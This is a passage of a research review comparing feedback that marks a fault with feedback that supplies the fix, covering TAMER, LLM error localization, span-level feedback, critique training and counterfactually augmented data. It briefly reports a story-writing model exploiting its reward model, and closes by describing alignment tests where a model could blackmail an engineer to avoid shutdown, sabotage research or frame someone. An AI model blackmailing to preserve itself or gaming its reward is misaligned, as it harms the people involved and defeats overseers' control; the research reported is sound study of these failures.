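Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, started from TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's verdict on each action. In their version, whenever the teacher says that an action was bad, she can add one of two things. She can name a better action for the same situation, as in "you should have turned left", or describe a situation in which the action would have been right, as in "going straight would have been fine if the door had been open". The agent learns from three terms:

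loss = error on the original verdict + error on the alternative + similarity penalty.

The similarity penalty makes the agent's neural network represent the bad example and its good counterpart differently.

The researchers tested this in three small simulated tasks, with a trained program as the teacher. Agents that received better actions learned faster than those that received only verdicts, especially early in training. Alternative situations helped less, and not in every task. When about a quarter of the feedback was random, better actions still sped up learning, but alternative situations did not. An agent can use a better action the next time it reaches the same situation, but it may not know how to reach the situation the teacher described.

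Part of the benefit could have come from having more examples. To check this, Karalus and Lindner gave some agents a correct but unrelated example with each criticism, and these agents learned more slowly than those given relevant alternatives. But the researchers also switched off the similarity penalty for this test, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from relevance. They didn't measure how much effort people need to think of an alternative, or test the idea with COACH, which treats feedback as relative to the agent's usual behaviour.

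In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) studied the people giving the advice. They asked 20 students to help an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which it can do only by rocking back and forth to build up speed. Ten students judged the agent's last action as right or wrong, and the other ten told it whether to go left or right next. All the students were first told how to solve the task. They had half a second at each step to press one of two keys, but they could adjust this time limit and stop whenever they wanted.

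The students who suggested actions were about twice as accurate as those who judged them, and gave advice on more than twice as many steps. The difference in accuracy was very clear even with so few people, but the evidence that they gave more advice was weaker (p = 0.037). Those who judged actions gave positive verdicts 66% of the time on average. Thomaz and colleagues had found the same tendency toward positive feedback in people training a simulated robot to bake.

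Bignold and colleagues think that slow reactions explain much of the gap in accuracy. If "go right" arrives one step late, it is usually still good advice, because the car should keep going the same way for many steps. But a late "wrong" applies to the agent's latest action, and an untrained agent rarely does the same thing twice in a row. Consistent with this, most of the mistaken suggestions came near the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. The students were advising the agent on its next action rather than correcting a past one. Suggestions would probably lose some of their advantage in a task where the right action changes at every step.

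## Do language models learn more from being shown the fault or from being given the fix?

A language model's trajectory is text, so a teacher can underline a faulty sentence about as easily as she can rewrite it. She can also cut the text off just before the fault and have the model continue from there, which is hard to do with a robot that has already hit something. Researchers can therefore test separately whether a model can find a fault and whether it can repair one. A model that can repair faults but not find them may need only a mark, while one that can't write a better sentence needs to be given the fix.

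### Telling a model where it went wrong

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran this test on the models of the time in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve problems step by step in five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, people marked the first wrong step in each solution and agreed almost perfectly about where it was. For the fifth, closing brackets in the right order, a program did most of the marking.

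The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step in each solution, or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, but was right only 53% of the time even with its best prompt. PaLM 2 never got above 25% overall.

Yet PaLM 2 could often repair its own solutions when the researchers supplied the location of the mistake. They kept every step before the marked one, sampled up to eight new versions of the marked step until one differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. They didn't tell the model what was wrong. To see how much retrying alone helped, they also restarted solutions from random steps.

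| Task | Wrong answers put right, true location | Wrong answers put right, random location |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking objects | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets | 18% | 5% |

Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a faulty step, and restarting these turned up to 11% of all the originally right answers into wrong ones, depending on the task. Whether marks help overall therefore depends on how accurate the model already is. In the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, while one with 99% accuracy would drop to 92.8%.

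The researchers misplaced some of the marks on purpose and found that the gains outweighed the losses in most tasks once about 60 to 70% of the marks were right. They also trained a smaller model to find errors and tested it only on tasks it had not trained on. It beat PaLM 2 in four of the five tasks, but it never found more than 38% of the error locations.

### A correct solution is not the same as a correction

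Perhaps the models failed to find errors because they couldn't solve the problems. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by giving six models a correct solution alongside the faulty one. In a third condition, the model rewrote the correct solution to follow the student's method, changing only what it had to, and then used this version to look for the error.

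The table shows how often four of the models found the first error in the harder of two sets of maths problems. Random guesses were right 9.5% of the time.

| Model | Faulty solution only | With a correct solution | With a corrected version of the student's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 22% | 29% | 21% |

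The correct solution works like a demonstration. In one example, it used a different method and took three steps instead of the student's six, so nearly every line differed from the student's, though most of the differences were harmless. The rewritten version is a correction that matches the student's work up to the error, so the first difference shows where the error is. A fix therefore also marks the error when it stays close to the original, but may not when it starts afresh.

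Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the student's error in place and added false steps later to reach the right final answer, so the first difference between the student's solution and the corrected one pointed to the wrong step. The model could solve many of the problems by itself, but across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and finding the error in someone else's attempt.

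### Newer models find more of their errors

The 2023 result no longer holds for the tasks that produced it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same five tasks to models trained to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3 found the first error in 64 to 92% of solutions, depending on the task, compared with 17 to 62% for GPT-4. Training to reason seems to account for part of the gain. The reasoning version of one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51% on word sorting, compared with 3% for the ordinary version, although the two scored almost the same on tracking objects.

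Von Recum and colleagues also inserted false steps and invented facts into the reasoning of nine open models, using problems the models had already solved. The models usually still reached the right answer. They often recovered after phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning in a way that removed such phrases.

Longer, messier work is harder to check. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, the best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. An early mistake can make many later steps wrong, so it is easier to see that a run has failed than where the failure began. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar gap in algebraic proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged whether a proof was valid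 99% of the time, but its score fell to 74% when it also had to explain the steps in detail.

In open-ended writing, it is less clear what counts as finding the fault. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models answers to questions about images and asked them for the first unsuitable token (a word or part of a word). GPT-6 chose the same place as a human annotator in 24% of the faulty answers. It left alone only 17% of the answers that the annotators had accepted and tried to correct the rest. But people disagree about this too. In a separate set of 21 image descriptions, two annotators chose exactly the same place 31% of the time, so much of GPT-6's apparent failure may reflect the lack of a single right answer.

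How a model sets out its work also matters. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write one complete, numbered thought at a time. The models located their errors more reliably this way than in continuous text. When told which answers were wrong, they could find the faulty thought, restart from there and improve their accuracy by 20 to 40%. The gain was smaller when the models also had to decide whether an answer was wrong, and some older self-correction methods spoiled more answers than they fixed. So telling a model only that its answer is wrong can be valuable if the model can find and fix the error itself.

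### When a mark is enough to make the repair

Samanta and colleagues point out that restarting from a correct beginning requires only the abilities the model needed to write the original answer. Marking the fault doesn't provide a step that the model would never write.

Stating the fix also adds little to marking the fault when there are few alternatives. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on puzzles that required turning one set of resources into another by applying exchange rules. The models wrote out their search, and after each exchange they had to record whether the resulting set was new or already seen. Confusing these two cases accounted for about two-thirds of first errors.

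A model that continued from such an error without help succeeded 16.5% of the time. Repairing the faulty step raised this to 45.4%, and a hint that gave only the correct kind of step (new or already seen) raised it to 44.5%. With only two options, ruling out one identifies the other, so a mark would have conveyed as much as this hint, but ordinary prose rarely limits the options to two.

Repairing a single error helped less on very hard questions. Li and colleagues studied errors that two newer models made on graduate-level science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Only 16% of the errors recurred at least half the time when the model was asked about the faulty step in isolation, so most looked more like slips than gaps in knowledge. Repairing one of the persistent errors raised accuracy by 23 to 24 percentage points on the science questions, but only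 from 6% to 11% over both sets of questions. Even after the repair, the models often lacked the knowledge to finish the answer.

If a model doesn't understand why a step is wrong, telling it the reason can help more than pointing out the step. In a test on 200 problems with images, *MMErroR* (2026) found that showing models a faulty line of reasoning hardly helped them answer. Marking the faulty step helped a little, and naming the type of error helped most.

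All of these experiments repaired answers that the model had already started. They didn't change the model, so it could make the same mistake again. Preventing that requires training the model on the feedback.

### Rewards for single steps and passages

The simplest way to train on marks is to turn them into rewards. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. A process reward model trained on such labels estimates how likely each step is to be right. Suppose it gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. Multiplying them gives the whole solution a score of 0.08, mostly because of the third step. A reward based only on the wrong final answer would be 0 and would not identify the faulty step. Wu and colleagues, also in 2023, extended the idea to ordinary writing by using separate rewards for different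 passages and different kinds of fault.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* reports that labelling steps works substantially better than labelling only outcomes, because it makes credit assignment more precise. But step labels are expensive, which has led researchers to automate them. They are also hard to define for work whose steps aren't clearly right or wrong.

These rewards mark a step as right or wrong. They make a faulty step less likely but don't show the model what to write instead, so it has to find a better step by chance. A model that writes the right step once in every 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to produce one that can be rewarded, and a model that never writes it can't learn it from these rewards.

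### People mark the faults and the model writes the fixes

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used marks to produce better text rather than rewards. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answer demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers.

Four annotators read two answers to each question. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and chose their reasons from a list, which included "It repeats itself unnecessarily". They also said which answer they preferred overall. Across the 277 annotated answers, they highlighted 1,303 passages they disliked and 145 they liked.

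The model then received its own answer, the highlights, the reasons and the source document. It rewrote one disliked passage at a time, working from beginning to end. If a⁰ is the original answer, this produces a chain a⁰, a¹, a², …, a\*, in which each version deals with one more complaint. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on different pairs of answers:

- Ordinary comparisons taught the model to prefer whichever of two independent answers the annotator had chosen.
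- First edits taught it to prefer a¹ to a⁰.
- Full rewrites taught it to prefer a\* to a⁰.
- Stepwise edits taught it to prefer each version to the one before it.

Human judges and an automated judge then compared the trained models' answers to new questions. The table gives the results as Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins comparisons.

| Training | Rating from people | Rating from automated judge |
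|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number of pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1634 | 1629 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 169-point lead of stepwise edits over ordinary comparisons means that people would prefer the answers from stepwise edits about 73% of the time. But the human ratings include only 263 judgements about 40 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%. The automated judge's 2,898 comparisons give a lead of between 207 and 291 points, so stepwise edits probably beat ordinary comparisons, at least for a model of this size. The experiment found no clear difference between stepwise edits and full rewrites, so it doesn't show that a series of small fixes teaches more than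 one large one.

Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and compare a pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds they took just to compare them. Both tasks required reading a difficult question and two long answers, which probably took most of the time. An ordinary comparison yields one pair for training, whereas the full procedure yields about ten.

The annotators agreed moderately about which answer was better, but hardly at all about exactly which passages to mark and why. In Tyen and colleagues' logic tasks, by contrast, agreement about the first wrong step was nearly perfect. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement needn't mean real disagreement, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might have accepted each other's marks. The researchers didn't check this. If they are right, a model shouldn't treat an unmarked passage as approved.

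The experiment also can't show what the marks would have achieved alone, because the model saw the reasons whenever it rewrote a passage. A reason like "too wordy" comes close to telling the model what to do. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving out the reasons in a future study, so that the model would have to guess what was wrong.

Pairs that differ by a single edit also caused trouble in training. Direct preference optimisation, a common method for training on pairs, depends on the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse text. If training lowers the log probability of the better text by 2 and that of the worse text by 5, the gap grows by 3 and training appears to succeed, even though the model has become less likely to write either text. With stepwise edits, this method sometimes ruined the model, and a variant designed for such similar pairs gave the best results.

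### Why a person's own wording can be harder to learn

CH-Wang and colleagues had the model, rather than the annotators, write the fixes because editing is hard work for people and because they hoped the model could learn to reproduce text it had written itself.

A person who rewrites a faulty paragraph usually changes many words that had nothing to do with the fault. Training then pushes the model towards all of these changes, most strongly towards the words it had assigned the lowest probability, so the model may learn more of the person's style than of the correction itself. As in behavioural cloning, this training also gives the model little practice in continuing from its own sentences.

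Yang and colleagues used perplexity to measure how far edited text departs from what a model would write. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability that the model gives each token. The model's own fresh answers had a perplexity of 1.17, which means a typical probability of about 85% per token. Answers that people had edited by hand had a perplexity of 1.60, or about 63% per token.

The onPanda tool keeps the answer closer to the model's own writing. The annotator clicks on the first unsuitable token and picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely candidates, or types one if none is suitable. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The annotator repeats this until the answer is acceptable. In one example, an annotator changed "triangles" to "shapes", let the model continue, and later replaced the beginning of "parallelogram"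 with "trapezoid".

Each click is both a mark and a correction. In an answer of 200 tokens, choosing where to click conveys at most 7.6 bits, and choosing among 20 candidates adds at most 4.3. The annotator supplies little text but still controls the answer's direction. In the company's regular use of the tool, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in accepted answers, annotators picked 2.1% from the candidates, and they typed the remaining 0.9%.

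In a small trial, three annotators worked on 21 image descriptions, using each of three methods on a third of them in rotation.

| Method | Median time per description | Mean time | Perplexity | Descriptions with an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank four answers | 336 s | 684 s | 1.16 | 11 of 21 |
| Edit an answer by hand | 681 s | 711 s | 1.60 | 21 of 21 |
| Correct a token and continue | 330 s | 516 s | 1.18 | 21 of 21 |

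Correcting tokens saved time partly because a mistake often recurs later in an answer. Someone editing a finished answer has to find every instance, but if she corrects the first one before the model writes the rest, the model usually stays consistent with the correction. The ranking results show the limit of comparing answers, since none of the four was good enough for nearly half the descriptions.

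The trial is too small to settle how much time the method saves. The annotators worked for the company that built the tool, and each method used different software, so the interface may explain some of the difference. People preferred the token-corrected answers to the hand-edited ones in only 55% of pairs. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on the data, so they showed that the corrected text stays close to the model's own but not that a model learns more from it. They also expect the advantage to shrink when a model makes so many mistakes that the annotator has to correct it constantly.

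### Training on the critique or on the revised answer

A written critique can both identify a fault and give a fix, and a model can learn from either. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Their learner, Llama 3.1 8B, answered a question, received a critique from a much larger model and tried again. They wanted it to do better on its first attempt at new questions, without a critique.

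One of their methods trains the model on its revised answers. It raises or lowers the probability of giving the revised answer in response to the original question, without the critique, according to

advantage = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts.

The comparison with first attempts matters because a helpful critique can make all the revised answers right. If a critique gives each revised answer a 95% chance of being right, all the answers in a group of eight will be right 66% of the time. Comparing those eight only with each other would show no difference, so the model would learn nothing from them even though the critique had worked.

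Even a model's own revision may be something it would rarely write without the critique. If each token is 5% less likely without the critique, a 200-token answer is about 28,000 times less likely. In statistical theory, weighting each answer by this ratio corrects for the difference, but the weights vary so much that they made training unstable. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving out the weights and accepting some bias.

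The other method trains the model to predict the critique of its first answer, alongside ordinary training on rewards. The model practises describing what is wrong without having to copy the revised answer. The table shows first-attempt results, as percentages correct for the first three tasks and a score out of 10 for stories.

| Task | Rewards only | Trained on revised answers | Trained to predict critiques |
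|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Finding the shortest path | 39% | 83% | 91% |
| Competition maths | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Writing stories | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Both methods beat training on rewards alone, by a wide margin on the puzzles. Predicting the fault worked better for puzzles and for this set of maths problems, while learning from the fix worked better for stories. Song and colleagues suggest that revised stories are easier to learn from because they stay closer to what the model would have written.

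Showing the model critiques during reinforcement learning was not enough by itself. After such training, it scored 35% on first attempts at the truth-teller puzzles, slightly below the result for rewards alone. Training on revised answers also worked much less well when, instead of a critique, the model received only a statement of whether its answer was correct, which gave it a reason to try again but little help in improving the answer.

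This is the closest existing test of showing the fault against giving the fix, but it doesn't completely separate the two. A single critique can locate an error, explain it and suggest a repair, so a model that learns to predict critiques may learn some fixes too. The critic was also far more capable than the learner, so its critiques may have contained knowledge that an ordinary user wouldn't have. The researchers also didn't test whether a lesson spread to situations where it didn't belong, as happened with the feedback about emojis.

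*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) found that descriptions of faults can also make a better reward model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Claude wrote a detailed assessment of each story and scored it. A small reward model learned to imitate these judgements and graded the stories during training. The researchers updated it with new assessments every few hundred steps.

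With enough full assessments, containing both comments and scores, the reward model worked as well as having the expert grade every story. When it was trained on the same amount of data but only the scores, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, and its grades stayed high while the expert's opinion of its stories fell. In a smaller test, the reward model learned as much from written comments alone as from comments and scores together.

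The comments may not fully explain the result. The reward model that learned from them also wrote out an assessment before giving a grade, while the one that learned from scores produced a number directly. The extra reasoning may have made the first model harder to exploit. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, whose comments may be easier for another model to learn from than a person's.

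## Does marking the relevant part, changing it or explaining it best prevent the wrong lesson?

A model that relies on the wrong cue can do well on any test that resembles its training data, so a remedy must be tested where the cue stops working. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained simple classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones by giving each word a weight. "Horror" got one of the most negative weights and "romance" one of the most positive. Both words describe a film's genre rather than the reviewer's opinion, and neither helps classify reviews of products such as kettles.

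A teacher could highlight the words that express an opinion, such as "dull and badly acted". She could rewrite the review so that it praises the film but is still about a horror film. Or she could explain that the genre doesn't show whether the reviewer liked the film. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies separately. The main experiments with highlights and edits used small classifiers and game-playing agents around 2020, while those with explanations used large language models in 2026.

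### Blurring what the teacher did not highlight

One way to use a highlight is to penalise the model for attending to anything else. If the model can produce a map of how much each part of an image affected its output, the training loss can include the average squared difference between that map and the teacher's highlights. Such methods have improved how well image classifiers generalize. Another way is to alter everything outside the highlight and train the model to give the same output.

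Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in agents that learn by trial and error. In their own method, EXPAND, the teacher watches a recorded run, judges actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. The program then makes several copies of each image in which everything outside the boxes is blurry. The agent learns from the game's own reward and from a second loss,

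loss = verdict loss + 0.1 · invariance loss.

The verdict loss is positive if the agent rates an action the teacher called bad above all others, or rates another action above one she called good. The program calculates it for the original image and the blurred copies. The invariance loss is the average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)| over all actions and copies, where Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value and f(s) is a blurred copy of the situation s.

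Suppose the robot with the tray learns this way, and its owner calls a fast pass bad and draws a box around the vase. In the original image, the robot values going fast at 5 and going slowly at 4. In the blurred copy, it values them at 3 and 4. Only the background has changed, so something there, perhaps the colour of the rug, was raising the value of going fast. The verdict loss is zero only when the bad action's value is at least a fixed margin below that of the best alternative. With a margin of 1, the loss is 5 − (4 − 1) = 2 for the original image and 0 for the copy, where going fast is already 1 below going slowly. The invariance loss is the average difference between the two images' values, (2 + 0)/2 = 1. It pulls the two sets of values together, and the verdict determines which set should change.

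Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, using trained agents to give the verdicts and hand-written programs to produce the highlights. EXPAND clearly beat agents that learned from verdicts alone in four of the five games. In the fifth, the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it only matched the better of them. In the taxi game and Pong, it reached near-optimal play with 35% less experience.

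Penalising the agent for attending to the wrong places worked far worse, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. The researchers suspect that matching the teacher's attention conflicted with seeking reward. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the highlights didn't help and sometimes did harm, so EXPAND's advantage came from where the teacher had drawn the boxes, not just from having more images.

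In a trial with human trainers on Enduro, a driving game, each method used at most 30 minutes of a person's time. Trainers gave 16% fewer verdicts when they also highlighted (2,026 on average, compared with 2,405), yet the agents that received highlights did significantly better. Highlighting was quick because software had already outlined the cars and lanes, so people mostly had to remove the irrelevant ones. The researchers ran each method only three times.

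All these agents played the games they had trained on, so the results show that highlights speed up learning but not that they prevent the wrong lesson. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) tested text classifiers in new conditions in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*. They used highlighted words to help train models to recognise favourable and unfavourable text. The highlights made little difference to accuracy in the ordinary test, which uses text from the same source as the training data, but significantly improved it on text from several other sources. They also found that highlights help with some tasks and not with others.

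### Rewriting a review so that the verdict flips

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to edit each film review until the opposite verdict fitted, changing only what they had to. For example, an unfavourable review of a horror film became a favourable review of the same film. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

If 80 out of 100 reviews that mention "horror" are unfavourable, the word is a useful cue for a classifier. Editing all 100 to reverse their verdicts, while keeping the word, adds 80 favourable reviews and 20 unfavourable ones. There are now 100 of each, so "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. "Dull" still does, because the editor removes it whenever an unfavourable review becomes favourable. The editor doesn't need to notice that the classifier was relying on genre. Classifiers trained on the original and edited reviews together gave little weight to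 irrelevant words like "horror".

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked why a model would rely on genre in the first place, when the opinion is there to read. Their answer is that the model reads the opinion imperfectly. In a simple linear model, let y be the verdict, x₁ the opinion and x₂ the genre. The weight that the model learns for genre is

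w₂ = (Var(x₁) · Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂) · Cov(x₁, y)) / (Var(x₁) · Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)²).

Suppose the verdict y depends only on the opinion, with a true weight of 1. Opinion and genre each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so Cov(x₁, y) is 2 and Cov(x₂, y) is 1. If the model reads the opinion perfectly, the weight on genre, w₂, is (2 · 1 − 1 · 2)/(4 − 1) = 0. If misreading adds 1 to the variance of x₁, w₂ rises to (3 · 1 − 1 · 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.2, because genre now provides indirect evidence of the opinion.

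The same formula gives a rough idea of what highlights and edits should do. Blurring everything outside a highlight is like adding noise to the genre. An edit breaks the link between genre and opinion.

| Situation | Weight on opinion | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the opinion perfectly | 1 | 0 |
| It misreads the opinion | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| It misreads the opinion, and noise doubles the variance of genre | 0.64 | 0.09 |
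| It misreads the opinion, and edits remove the link with genre | 0.67 | 0 |

With enough noise, the third row approaches the fourth. So a highlight that covers everything relevant could work as well as an edit, if training hides the rest thoroughly. But Kaushik and colleagues point out that, in practice, an edited review is just another training example, while it was less clear how to train large neural networks on highlights. They also call their analysis speculative, since real text doesn't divide neatly into two numbers.

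### How edits and highlights did on other sources

To test edits in new conditions, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp business reviews. One training set contained 3,400 original reviews. Another of the same size contained 1,700 originals and an edited version of each. They also tried four programs that automatically flipped a review's verdict. The table shows the accuracy of BERT, a language model widely used at the time.

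| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Originals and the best automatic edits for each test | 78.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Three other kinds of classifier also did better with human edits than with original reviews, by 1.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The comparison controls for the number of reviews but not for the extra work of editing half of them.

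The researchers then compared edits and highlights as ways to identify the words that matter in a review, rather than as ways to train a model. If the words people edited or highlighted are the ones that matter, replacing them with random words before training should lower accuracy on other sources the most. Replacing all the other words should lower it much less and might even raise it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a simple classifier that weights words.

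| Words replaced in the training reviews | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Words that editors changed | −11 | −28.7 |
| All other words in those reviews | −10 | +1.5 |
| Words that people highlighted | −11 | −16.9 |
| All other words in those reviews | −17.3 | −14.6 |

The edited words fit the prediction very well. The highlighted words fit it only weakly in this classifier, but much better in Longformer, a larger model. Replacing them lowered Longformer's score on Yelp by 26.4 points, while replacing everything else raised it by 3.9. Words that automatic methods picked out as influential did not show the expected pattern, so people's choices contained information that these methods missed.

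The edits and highlights came from different collections of reviews, so the larger contrast for edits may be unrelated to editing. The test is also weak evidence of which remedy produces the better model, because no model was trained on the highlights as highlights.

### Edits protect only what the editors changed

An edit can also teach a model to ignore something that matters. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain this with natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the second says that the two children are eating something. An editor makes the second sentence contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking".

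The word "two" now appears once with each verdict, just as "horror" did, so the pair doesn't teach the model to give it any weight. But the number of children does matter, because changing "two" to "three" would also have made the second sentence false. A model can't tell from this pair alone whether a feature the editor left unchanged is relevant. Larian and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in feedback from a single environment. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can lead to larger errors than editing none if the edited features carry too little of the information.

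They then sorted real edits by type and trained a model on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples to control for the amount of data. The columns show accuracy on different types of edit.

| Training data | Swapped words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75% | 75% | 74% | 69% |
| Edits that swap words | 80% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
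| Edits that insert words | 68% | 79% | 66% | 55% |

Each set of edits improved accuracy on its own type and lowered it on all the others shown. Edits that replaced whole phrases did better across types, probably because that category is so broad. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on edits that swapped words improved accuracy on every type. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples belonged to edited pairs, so the rest may have kept the model from ignoring everything the editors left unchanged.

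The earlier paper by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton already contained a sign of the problem. They had people edit either the first or the second sentence of an inference pair. A model trained only on edited first sentences was right on 66.3% of such pairs but only 50.1% of pairs with an edited second sentence. A model trained on edited second sentences was right on 67.0% of such pairs but only 47.4% of pairs with an edited first sentence.

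Training on both kinds, together with the originals, gave a more encouraging result.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, ordinary and edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Models trained on 8,300 examples that included edits did better on edited pairs than models trained on 500,000 examples without edits. The edits also removed a shortcut. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair could guess the right verdict 69% of the time, although the verdict depends on both sentences. When such a model was trained on the edited data as well, it was right only 44% of the time. However, the edited test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs, so they did not really test the models under new conditions.

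The advantage disappeared on inference pairs from other sources. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on deliberately difficult examples. Editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one, so the paper finds no obvious value in paying for edits as training data, though it still recommends them for tests.

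Edits therefore helped with reviews but not with inference, even with equal amounts of data. This may be because a reviewer expresses an opinion many times, so the editor has to change many different words. She can change the label of an inference pair by changing one word, and may make the same kind of edit every time. If she always inserts "not", the model learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that edited inference data strengthened this bias, along with a tendency to assume that sentences that share many words agree. When they kept the training set the same size but included more types of edit, accuracy on a different collection of inference pairs rose.

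Small edits make each pair easy to interpret, as in the earlier example where the owner says "same path, slowly", but different pairs in a collection also need to change different things. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) gave up some of this precision for more variety. They had a language model write looser versions of film reviews, which changed more of the wording but still resembled the originals. Training on these improved accuracy on data from the same source and from other sources, and in some settings it beat training on people's minimal edits.

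### Pairs that should make no difference

In the studies of edited text, every edit changed the verdict. A teacher can also change something and say that the verdict stays the same. Stephan and colleagues did this with prompts that a piece of feedback didn't apply to, and Ngui and colleagues did it with the closed cup that a robot could safely carry past a laptop.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to the reward models used in training language models. Its method, Crome, begins with a list of the qualities that ought to affect the score for a given task, such as accuracy. A language model then writes new versions of answers to make two sets of pairs:

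- In causal pairs, one answer is better or worse than the other in a single listed quality. The reward model learns to prefer the better one.
- In neutral pairs, the answers differ in ways that shouldn't matter, such as style. Either their relevant content is the same, or the question has nothing to do with them, so that their content is irrelevant too.

For example, a neutral pair might match a short correct answer with a padded version of the same content, which pushes the reward model toward scoring them equally. Adding a causal pair, in which one answer gets a fact wrong, pushes it toward scoring accuracy.

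Such pairs could help prevent the reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues found. They could also guard against overcorrection, such as the apparent dislike of length that Fein and colleagues observed, because a neutral pair penalises a preference in either direction.

Joshi and He's objection applies here too. If the list of qualities leaves out a relevant one, such as admitting uncertainty, no causal pair will train the reward model to score it higher. Worse, if a neutral pair varies that quality along with the style, the model learns to ignore it. The pairs also work only if the language model changes nothing beyond what it was supposed to change.

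### Training on the reasons

A teacher who explains her reasons can cover cases that she would never think to edit. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Anthropic's Claude models. The tests put a model in charge of tasks at a fictional organisation and gave it a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In the best-known test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

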